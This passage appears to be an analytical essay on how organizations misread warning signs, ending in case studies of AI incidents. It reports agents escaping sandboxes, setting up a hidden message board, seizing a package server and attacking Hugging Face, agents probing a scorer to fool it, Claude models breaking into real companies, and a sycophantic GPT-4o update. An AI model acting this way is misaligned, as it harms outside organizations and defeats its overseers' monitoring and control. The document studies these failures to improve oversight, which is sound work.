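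The rover's operators already had a figure for the risk, and the near misses gave them no reason to revise it. Surviving a few storms should give some reassurance to someone who has no idea how dangerous storms are. If she starts out thinking that any failure rate is as likely as any other, three safe storms lower her estimate of the chance of failure in the next one from one in two to one in five. Dillon and Tinsley checked whether people had lowered their estimates in this way, and concluded that they felt safer after the near misses without necessarily believing that the probability of failure had fallen.

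Each of the three short logs might count as a near miss, since no harm is known to have followed. That is mildly reassuring about how much damage the agent does when it turns off its log, but the short logs also show that it can and sometimes does turn it off, which nobody knew before. People who classify such a run as "delivered working code" register the lack of harm but overlook this new information about the agent.

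### A blocked breathing tube

Participants in all of these experiments made a single judgment, but doctors, engineers and firefighters act on a first guess, see what happens and then guess again. Jenny Rudolph, an organizational researcher, studied this process for her 2003 doctoral thesis by putting about 40 trainee anesthetists, one at a time, in a realistic simulated operating room.

Each trainee took over the care of a patient who needed her appendix out urgently. The patient, a computerized mannequin, became hard to ventilate because something was partly blocking the breathing tube. The signs suggested bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways that anesthetists see fairly often, but the usual drugs for it did not work.

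Rudolph found four patterns. A few trainees stalled and hardly proposed or tested anything. Some fixated on bronchospasm and kept treating it, explaining away each failure. Others, whom Rudolph called diagnostic vagabonds, thought of one diagnosis after another but never stayed with any long enough to test it properly. The adaptive trainees also tended to start with a plausible diagnosis, but they tested it, gave it up when the results did not fit, and moved on to the next.

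The vagabonds did not settle early on a diagnosis and still could not help the patient, which counts against the usual advice to keep an open mind.

Rudolph, J. Bradley Morrison and John Carroll built a computer model of these patterns, published in 2009 as *The Dynamics of Action-Oriented Problem Solving*. In the model, a doctor starts treating a patient based on a leading diagnosis. Working through the treatment produces new information, which counts against the diagnosis if it is wrong. But the more plausible the diagnosis already seems, the more the doctor interprets new information as supporting it. Meanwhile, the doctor gradually develops an alternative diagnosis and switches to it when it seems more plausible than the first.

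The outcome depends on the relative speed of these processes. A much simpler calculation with invented numbers shows how. Say the doctor thinks bronchospasm is four times as likely as anything else. Each test result that doesn't fit halves those odds, but every minute spent treating bronchospasm makes the diagnosis feel more familiar and raises the odds by 20 percent. A doctor who runs one test a minute multiplies the odds by 0.6 each time and changes her mind after three minutes. Another doctor is equally biased and gets equally good evidence from each test, but she tests only every five minutes. Her odds rise by about 24 percent from one test to the next, and she never changes her mind.

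Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll concluded that some confirmation bias is useful. Without it, the doctor in their model becomes a "vagabond" who drops each diagnosis at the first sign against it, while too much makes her fixate on one. This gives some support to Weick's view that people need a plausible account to act, as long as acting on it quickly produces evidence that could prove it wrong. The model cannot show how often real people fixate, because the researchers chose its rules and fitted them to behavior they had already seen.

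If the model is right, the engineer with the short logs can reasonably start by assuming a bug. She should then repair the script at once and check whether the agent still turns off its log. It would be dangerous to assume a bug and leave the repair until next quarter.

### Imagining failure and appointing a critic

Several remedies are meant to make people look for evidence against their first explanation. In a premortem, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. Klein has cited a 1989 experiment as evidence that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it.

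In *Back to the Future*, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events, and separately varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when the event was certain. Its timing made little difference. The researchers counted and classified the reasons but did not test whether they were correct.

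Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. Students read a university's plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, rated their confidence in it, and then reviewed it in one of several ways. The premortem lowered their confidence more than listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. Lower confidence is useful if people were already overconfident, but a method that lowered confidence in every plan, good or bad, would produce the same result.

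A team could still use the idea for the three short logs. Its members could assume that the agent was certainly hiding something, list what else they would then expect to find, and look for those things. The list would not be evidence that the agent was hiding anything, and after an hour of inventing reasons for an event, people may find it more believable than they should.

Another remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view whether or not he believes the argument. Parrish and colleagues recommended this after Yarnell Hill. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that it could replace real disagreement. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), she and two colleagues compared groups in which one member sincerely held a minority view with groups in which someone was openly assigned to argue for it. Sincere dissent led the other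 members to produce more and better solutions than any of the three versions of the assigned role that they tested. Related work by Nemeth suggested that people answering a devil's advocate mostly think up more arguments for what they already believe.

Other experiments found more benefit from assigned roles. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely. They also had more personal friction, which could make it harder to carry out their decisions, and the benefit may shrink when the misleading facts are stronger, according to the study. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues assigned each member to argue for a different option. These groups brought up more facts, both shared and unshared, than groups without assigned roles, but their decisions were not significantly better.

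The results are easier to reconcile than they look because the experiments measured different things. Nemeth's experiments measured how well people thought after hearing an objection, while the hidden-profile studies measured whether groups found the answer that their members' combined information supported. An appointed critic can bring out a missing fact even if nobody takes the critic seriously, but is less likely to make people reconsider a fact they already have.

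It is less clear whether ordinary disagreement helps. Stasser and Titus had expected it to. In 18 of their partly informed groups, they split the initial support between B and C to prevent a consensus on either. Of the 17 that reached a decision, only 2 chose A, the best candidate, compared with 5 of 21 groups that had leaned toward B. But in 2006, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave a personnel decision to 135 groups of three and found the opposite. Groups whose members disagreed at the start did better than groups that agreed, even if nobody initially favored the best candidate. Their experiment was larger and designed to test the effect of disagreement, so it probably deserves more weight.

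A company cannot order someone to disagree sincerely, but it can find out before the meeting who already disagrees, for example by having each person write down an explanation for the short logs without seeing anyone else's. The students choosing a president also wrote down individual answers, but the experimenters collected the forms and the groups never saw them.

### Teams of AI agents

AI companies now use AI agents for some of their checking. These agents often work in teams, so it matters whether the teams have similar failings. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams did better on business goals and worse on ethical ones. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why.

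In their main test, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient, but they could not meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of those cases requires treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. A program that stays within budget can treat at most 14 patients, so it misses at least half of the cases.

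Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent working alone with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers who could not message one another. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the teams' programs for detecting sepsis had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A company could not have predicted a team's behavior from a single agent's, or from the team's results on another task.

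To look for diffusion of responsibility, the researchers had another model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed that it was missing patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents did. Each programmer tended to finish its own module and then stop. Some noticed the harm but said that another agent should deal with it, or that it did not need fixing. When the researchers adjusted for the three behaviors, the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4. Noticing the harm was not enough. After adjusting for the other two behaviors, runs in which an agent noticed the harm scored 18 points lower, while runs in which an agent tried to fix it scored 36 points higher.

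The researchers then tried several remedies. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points, for the remedies they analyzed most closely and, for comparison, the single agent.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
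| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, and was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. The remedies a company would probably think of first were not enough. Telling all eight that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably work, and neither did telling them to report concerns to the manager. Having agents review one another's modules was not enough either, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

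The safety lead made no difference on the sepsis task with the oldest model, Claude Opus 4.1, and its average benefit on the news task was too small to distinguish from chance. Adding the written specification made the results more consistent. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, so Srinivasan and colleagues inferred that it worked by making each agent more cautious.

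The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangements did cause the differences in safety scores. The explanation for those differences is less certain, because the researchers only observed the agents' testing and fixing. The model that read the records also knew how each run had turned out, though it was told to quote evidence for everything it marked and not to reason backward from the result. On the news task, the three behaviors accounted for only 16 percent of the single agent's advantage, so something else must have produced most of that gap.

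A high safety score does not always mean good judgment. A program that treats every patient catches every case of sepsis, and 31 percent of all runs on that task had a perfect safety score. The warnings were also unambiguous, because an agent that ran the program could see how many patients it had missed. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence about whether anyone on a team checks the results, but little about how a team of agents would interpret an ambiguous warning, such as three logs that stop early for no obvious reason.

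### What a laboratory can and cannot reproduce

Perrow's objection to accident investigations doesn't apply to experiments, because experimenters count every group, including those that did well, and know the right answer because they built it into the task. They can also separate causes that always occur together in a real company. At NASA, the engineers' doubts, the managers' rank and the launch date were all present in the same call, whereas Stasser and Titus could change who knew what and keep everything else the same.

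But experimenters nearly always include a real problem for the group to find. Smoke did come through the vent, the popular candidate was the worse choice, and the obvious diagnosis was wrong. Outside the laboratory, the popular candidate is often the best one and the obvious diagnosis is usually right. These studies can show that groups miss problems, but not how often a harmless explanation is mistaken.

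Experiments that include only dangerous cases can also make a remedy look better than it is, because they don't measure false alarms. Suppose a company sees 1,000 anomalies, of which 20 are dangerous, and a new procedure raises the share of dangerous ones it catches from 20 to 60 percent. The procedure also raises the share of harmless ones that cause an alarm from 5 to 20 percent. The company then catches 12 dangerous anomalies instead of 4, but has 196 false alarms instead of 49. The procedure may still be well worth adopting, even with about 18 extra false alarms for each extra dangerous anomaly caught.

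The participants also had very little at stake, with no customers waiting and no shares in a company. A student who reported harmless smoke risked a moment's embarrassment, while an engineer who halts a product over a false alarm may damage her career. But the engineer, unlike the student, is paid to notice warning signs. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

Most of the sessions were also short, so they could not reproduce the years in which NASA's engineers grew used to eroded O-rings. But extra time can also help, since a team with a month can run tests that would not fit into half an hour.

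Researchers have done more to close the gap in expertise than any other gap between these experiments and real organizations. NASA staff rated the lucky manager much as students did, and the trainees who fixated on bronchospasm had medical degrees. Neither result suggests that experts are immune to these errors, although a trainee working alone differs from an experienced team whose members know one another's habits.

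Several of these limits are easier to remove in experiments on AI agents. A company can run the agents it uses, on its own code, hundreds of times and for as long as it likes. It could also include cases in which the odd log comes from an ordinary bug, and count how often the safety lead stops the work unnecessarily.

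## OpenAI's warning signs between May and July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. No employee had told them to. By then, OpenAI's staff had been seeing signs of trouble for about six weeks. The episode is better documented than any comparable one inside an AI company, because OpenAI published two detailed accounts and let outside researchers study the agents' logs, and some of its employees talked to reporters.

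OpenAI published both accounts on 26 August. The technical report includes a timeline that is often exact to the minute, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is a shorter post about the causes. The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could fetch software from an internal package server. Most of the warning signs came from that server.

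### Late May: notes between agents

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not get, so it left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, until the server became a message board. OpenAI had not intended these agents to communicate. By 26 May, some agents had also used the server to reach the internet, which their sandboxes should have prevented.

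Around that time, what OpenAI calls "an internal team" saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. Whatever the team did next, agents kept using the server for both purposes through June.

The team could easily have found harmless explanations. OpenAI trains some of its models to work together and does not consider communication between agents a problem in itself. It also gives some jobs limited internet access, so an agent that got online might just have had the wrong settings. And an agent that asks for a missing file is trying to do its job. OpenAI does not explain in either account whether the team reasoned this way.

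This was probably the most valuable warning, because it came while OpenAI was still training the model that later did most of the damage. OpenAI built that model for internal research and never meant to release it. The training took place in May and June, when the message board and internet access were both available. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for finding their own ways to communicate. By leaving the board in place, the company may therefore have helped teach the model to use one, which Weick would have called enactment.

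According to the same review, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same over the training run, but serious cases, such as one agent passing data to another, became much more common. An engineer who tracked only the overall rate would have missed this change. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the models were probing their surroundings and communicating more and more often, and that this was "not that hidden." The evidence was indeed in the company's records, but OpenAI measured these trends only after the incident, with monitoring programs that it had improved by studying what went wrong.

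### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

These responders understood the essential facts two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. They may not have known that agents had gained administrator access to the package server the day before, but they knew that agents meant to work alone were exchanging messages and getting into places where they did not belong.

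OpenAI gave no reason for the advice. One possible reason is that this was a hacking test. Agents rewarded for hacking are likely to scan networks, so the scan alone was little evidence of danger. The message board should have raised more concern, because nothing in the test required one. But people who have just found a reassuring explanation for an alert may well apply it to everything else they find.

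It is also unclear who made the decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on-call staff "determined" that the evaluation did not need to be stopped, but OpenAI wrote that they "advised" this. If they were advising someone, that person may have heard the conclusion without the facts behind it, which March and Simon call uncertainty absorption. The staff could have kept investigating while the evaluation ran, but OpenAI's timeline shows no further response until the server failed a week later.

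After the incident, OpenAI adopted a rule for the most severe alerts. If responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas before the *Challenger* launch it fell on the Thiokol engineers who wanted to delay. The rule would probably have stopped the run on 27 June, since the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. But it would have applied only if someone had first classified the alert as severe, and a person who thinks a hacking test is behaving normally might not do that.

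### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents used the package server so heavily that it became unavailable. The next day, while investigating another alert, responders found unauthorized accounts and programs on the server. They concluded that the agents had gained administrator control of it. They shut the server down, kept a copy of its storage and canceled the agents' passwords. By the end of 6 July, OpenAI had a rebuilt server running, had blocked the weakness the agents had used and had reported it to the software's developer. The company restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

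The responders worked quickly and competently on the problem they thought they had. But OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time about "the existence of the improvised message board" and did not appreciate the significance of the agents' communication. Other responders had identified the board eight days earlier.

Rebuilding the server also erased the message board, which OpenAI described as a side effect. This removed the most informative symptom, as blocking the logging command did in the invented case. The messages may have survived in the stored copy, but someone would have needed a reason to look for them there.

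The repair worked for about a day. Agents reached the internet again a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July and had set up a new message board by that afternoon. The rebuilt server had rejected three requests for outside addresses on 6 July, which may have been an earlier hint. An engineer could have taken these as proof that the repair worked or as a sign that agents were still trying to get out. OpenAI listed the requests in its timeline but did not explain what had sent them or whether anyone noticed them at the time.

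In Rudolph and her colleagues' computer model, acting on a first guess is safe as long as the action quickly produces evidence that could overturn the guess. OpenAI acted quickly and the evidence soon followed, but it seems nobody was watching for it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI began a set of ExploitGym experiments on 8 July with tens of thousands of agents. A small trial run could have tested, with fewer agents, whether they still looked for ways around the barriers.

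### From customer to culprit

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and read many of the agents' records. They estimated that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

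Only those agents witnessed the attack as it happened, and none of them told OpenAI. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that only a handful of the 1,200 had considered doing so. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of its task, but that its task was impossible and its peers were "doing it." Unlike the students in the smoke-filled waiting room, this agent followed its peers after it had already written that something was wrong.

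Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, but it did not know which AI model was involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. This fits Weick's point about identity, since a customer asks the questions a possible victim would ask. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI's own agents had taken over one of its servers during a hacking test, but there is no sign that anyone connected the two events.

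At 12:03 on 19 July, the cybersecurity tool reported unusual use of credentials linked to the package server. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. At first, they had no reason to link the activity to Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service and contacted Hugging Face again. It had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

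The two companies could establish what had happened by comparing their records, without a new experiment. Vaughan's theory of structural secrecy predicts that people will change their minds in this way, although she was writing about units within one organization.

On both 27 June and 19 July, the same kind of tool raised the alarm and responders traced the activity to the same test. In June they let the run continue, but in July they began to stop it within six hours. By 19 July, agents were getting into the systems that ran OpenAI's own cloud services, which made the danger much easier to recognize, as it was in the emergencies where Fischer found a weaker bystander effect.

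### Scattered knowledge

The delay may have occurred because different people had different parts of the evidence. The table shows what each group knew, as far as OpenAI's accounts make clear.

| Group | Message board | Forbidden internet access | Takeover of the package server | Break-in at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, late May | Knew | Knew | Had not happened | Had not happened |
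| Responders, 27 June | Knew | Unclear | Unclear | Had not happened |
| Leaders of the response, 5–7 July | Did not know | Unclear | Knew | Had not happened |
| Staff who contacted Hugging Face, 17 July | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Knew, but not who was responsible |
| Responders, 20 July | Knew | Knew | Knew | Knew |

This resembles the hidden profiles of Stasser and Titus. In the invented example used earlier, the chance of danger starts at 2 percent and a halt is worthwhile above 10 percent. With those figures, someone who knew about the notes in May, the scan in June and the takeover in July would put the chance at 36 percent, while someone who knew only about the takeover would put it at 5.8 percent. If the leaders knew only about the takeover, they would have been right to restart the tests, even though the company as a whole had enough evidence to keep them off.

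Both figures are open to challenge. All three signals came from the same server and probably had overlapping causes, so the second and third should count for less than they do in the calculation. If each of those two was only 1.3 times as likely when the agents are dangerous, the chance of danger is about 9 percent, just below the threshold. But agents seizing control of a server is a much stronger signal than a log that stops early. If a takeover is even six times as likely when the agents are dangerous, it raises the chance from 2 to about 11 percent by itself. The leaders would then have had enough reason to keep the tests off, even without knowing about the message board.

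Scattered knowledge therefore explains well why the leaders misjudged how serious the July problem was, but it explains less well why they restarted the tests so soon. It explains the advice of 27 June even less, because the responders involved had found the scan, the message board and the agents' movement through the network, and had connected them all to one test.

### A security problem or a misaligned model

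Another explanation is that OpenAI's staff had the right facts but treated them only as a security problem. On 5 July, they opened a security incident and responded with security measures. OpenAI later wrote that it had "not yet understood" what the message board and the internet access implied for containment and alignment. After 20 July, it examined how it had trained the models and named four kinds of misaligned behavior that had contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals.

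Someone who sees a security problem asks which weakness the agents used and then closes it, while someone who sees misalignment asks why the agents were trying to get out and expects them to look for another weakness. The security explanation was a benign reading in the sense used here because it implied that a local fix would be enough, even though nobody at OpenAI would have called the takeover of a server harmless.

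The fix did not change the agents' reasons for trying. OpenAI counted 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 percent) that no model had ever solved. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board in July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the experts who built the test had suspected a few tasks might be impossible. OpenAI had also trained its research model to be unusually persistent. When the tests restarted, agents again faced tasks they could not solve and had no good way to give up.

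OpenAI worked out most of this afterward, and investigators still disagree about why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI wrote that the agents were mainly trying to cheat by looking up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues, who had more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. If people with that much evidence could not agree after a month, the on-call staff could hardly have settled the matter on 27 June. But the equivocality was about why the agents were doing this, and the staff did not need to resolve it to see that the agents had gone beyond what the test allowed, or to decide to pause.

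OpenAI may have treated the signs as a security problem as much because of its monitoring tools as because of how its staff were used to thinking. It already had programs that searched models' chains of thought for misbehavior, but it did not run them on these tests. It therefore depended on security tools, which detect activity such as network scans and misused passwords and alert security staff. An alert that quoted an agent's plan to get around its restrictions would have suggested a problem with the model's behavior instead.

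OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, the company had used the incident itself to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behavior, which weakens the estimate as evidence. An alert would also have helped only if people had acted on it. On 27 June, staff received an alert, investigated it correctly and still advised against stopping.

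The security frame alone doesn't easily explain that decision. Security staff normally want to remove an intruder they find on a network, and on 19 July they did stop the test. In June, the assumption that the intruder belonged there may have mattered more. If agents in a hacking test were responsible, staff could see the activity as the test going a little too far.

### Release pressure

The main evidence that OpenAI put speed ahead of safety is a New York Times investigation, which The Straits Times republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces its opening paragraphs. Months before the Hugging Face incident, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that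 the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response.

The reporters saw the messages themselves, which makes this better evidence than later recollections. It also doesn't fit the idea that everyone at OpenAI had sincerely overlooked the risk. The employees had identified the weakness that later mattered, and the reply, as reported, was about the schedule and did not dispute that the monitoring was inadequate.

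But the emails were about a missing safeguard, not the message board or any other odd behavior. They help explain why no program was reading the agents' reasoning in June and July. They do not show that the on-call staff were thinking about a release date on 27 June, or that the executives who received the emails ever heard about that day's alert. The model that did most of the damage was not meant for release, although OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, at the same time.

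According to Yang Liang's summary of the article for the Chinese site DoNews (2026), outside researchers who had found other security flaws at OpenAI also complained that the company did not take their reports seriously at first. Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of an AI security company, told the Times that OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a laboratory that had grown very fast and cared more about beating its competitors than about protecting its systems. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes all such reports seriously and acts on them promptly, and acknowledged that it needed to improve its security faster.

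Hugging Face also failed to act on a warning. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) cites the company's own investigation, which found that its security systems correctly combined the first signs into evidence of an attack but did not rate the alert as serious enough to call the on-call team. Nothing in the paper suggests that a release date contributed to this. So an organization can underrate a warning without the pressure that the Times described, even if that pressure made matters worse at OpenAI.

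The three explanations mostly complement each other. Pressure to finish the tests seems to have affected the outcome mainly by leaving them without suitable monitors, well before anyone had an alert to interpret. The warnings then reached security staff, who looked for a security problem and found one. When the server failed in July, the leaders lacked two earlier observations that might have made them doubt that repairing it was enough. In Vaughan's account of *Challenger*, production pressure also had much of its effect before the final meeting. This explanation is still weakest for the advice given on 27 June, which could have resulted from any of the three causes or from a reasonable judgment that turned out badly.

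### What the published accounts leave out

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing so much. Without its accounts, outsiders might never have learned about the team that saw the agents' notes in May, or about the advice of 27 June. OpenAI also admitted that it had handled early warnings poorly, though its two accounts differ slightly on how poorly. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, which means only that one was possible. In the blog post, it wrote that they "should have", accepting that it had made a mistake. In both, OpenAI added that this is clear in hindsight.

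That qualification is reasonable, because the agents exploited weaknesses that nobody had known about, and OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking other systems without authorization. Staff in June had no earlier disaster of this kind to learn from. OpenAI has also published no figures on how many similar alerts its cybersecurity tests produce. The on-call staff's advice would look more reasonable if they had let 99 other such runs continue without harm than if this had been the first alert of its kind. It might still have been wrong, since one break-in can do more harm than a hundred pauses.

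The larger gap is the lack of published testimony from OpenAI's on-call staff about what they were thinking. The Rogers Commission could ask Mulloy why he had not mentioned the O-rings to Aldrich, and he had to answer. OpenAI's technical report covers what the agents did in great detail but gives the advice of 27 June one sentence. It does not name a team, give reasons or mention whether anyone disagreed. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents, so it may eventually say more. It also had outside lawyers working on the response, and a company that may face claims for damages has reason to be careful in describing its employees' state of mind.

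The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues provides strong evidence about the agents' behavior but almost none about how employees interpreted the warnings. The investigators took no payment, and they stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They concentrated on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. The incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation process were outside their scope, and they did not check the claims in the company's report.

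### Incubation and normalization

Lemieux and Abouzeid, both at Georgetown University, tried to fit theories of crime, organizations and accidents to 18 incidents involving AI agents in 2026. They each coded the incidents separately, then resolved their disagreements. They had only incidents that someone had noticed and made public, and no cases without misbehavior for comparison, so they mostly claimed only that the incidents matched the pattern a theory describes, not that the theory explains what caused them.

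They describe the seven weeks between the first note on the package server and the July outage as an incubation period in Turner's sense. The label fits the first two weeks well, because agents were exchanging notes and, as far as anyone has reported, nobody at OpenAI knew. The label is more doubtful after that, because the internal team and the responders of 27 June noticed what was happening, and Turner did not count a poor response to a recognized warning as incubation. The rest of the period would count if they misunderstood what they noticed, but not if they understood it and failed to act. The published accounts don't establish which happened.

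Barkett and colleagues argued that AI companies are already normalizing deviance, as NASA did. Lemieux and Abouzeid call this an untested hypothesis for the organizations they studied. They point out that one episode at each organization cannot show that people repeatedly accepted a problem, and that no published history of decisions is long enough to test the idea.

OpenAI's response was closer to forgetting a warning than to getting used to it. Its employees did let the agents carry on three times, in late May, on 27 June and on 7 July, but in Vaughan's process each acceptance has to become the standard for the next. Different people seem to have made the three judgments, and the leaders in July could not have relied on an earlier decision to tolerate the message board, because they did not know it existed.

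Normalization may still have happened less visibly and over a longer period. On-call staff who had seen dozens of agents overstep the limits of hacking tests without causing harm could have come to regard this as routine. OpenAI could check this by reviewing its earlier alerts from such tests and comparing how staff justified each decision to continue. If normalization occurred, staff should have argued carefully for the earliest decisions and mostly referred back to those arguments in later ones.

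## First explanations checked by later investigation

Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the advice OpenAI's on-call staff gave on 27 June, but in some other cases they can compare the first explanation with what investigators learned later. Twice, an AI company accepted a harmless explanation and later publicly retracted it. Researchers have also investigated alarming behavior and found harmless causes.

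### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company's longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes how it had reviewed the update.

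OpenAI ran automated tests, safety tests and an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. Experienced employees also talk to each new model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off.

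OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

None of OpenAI's tests for new releases measured flattery, so the testers had no figure to weigh against the good results. Employees had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not made that work part of its reviews. The testers also did not name the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, Boisjoly similarly could not quantify his concern about the cold.

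The good results were weaker evidence than they seemed. As part of the update, OpenAI had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests measured such ratings too, among other things. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a more flattering model would do well on such a test, as would a more helpful one, and the result was little help in telling them apart. The testers' unease deserved more weight because they were more likely to feel it if something was wrong than if nothing was.

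It is hard to say how much more weight the testers' doubts deserved, because OpenAI has not published how often its testers have doubts about a model that turns out to be fine. If they object to half of all updates, one more objection is weak evidence of a problem. The company had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, so its managers had little experience to judge by.

By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had realized that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The results came back fast, as Rudolph and her colleagues' theoretical model requires, but users bore the risk. OpenAI has since promised to treat bad behavior by a model as a reason to block its release, even if the only evidence is an impression and the A/B test looks good.

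### Three intrusions and an "operational failure"

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether its Claude models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations.

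All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside firm called Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

After an unsuccessful search, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target and broke into that company's systems in four runs. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. The third model, which Anthropic used only for research, lost contact with its target and attacked another company's systems, but stopped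 after it identified the company as real.

Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure (a harness is the software that runs a test). The models arguably had good reason to think that everything they found was part of the exercise, since Anthropic had told them so. The newest of the three models also stopped by itself, which gave Anthropic "cautious optimism" about managing this kind of risk with tighter controls and continued alignment work. This interpretation was mostly benign, since the main remedy was to close an internet connection and monitor the tests more carefully.

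Anthropic took Mythos 5's written reasoning as a report of what the model believed. On that assumption, the model had made an honest error about whether the internet it was using was real. Much of the evidence against this reading was already in the same document. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026. Opus 4.7 recognized in all four runs that its target was real, and carried on each time. Anthropic reported these details and said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behavior.

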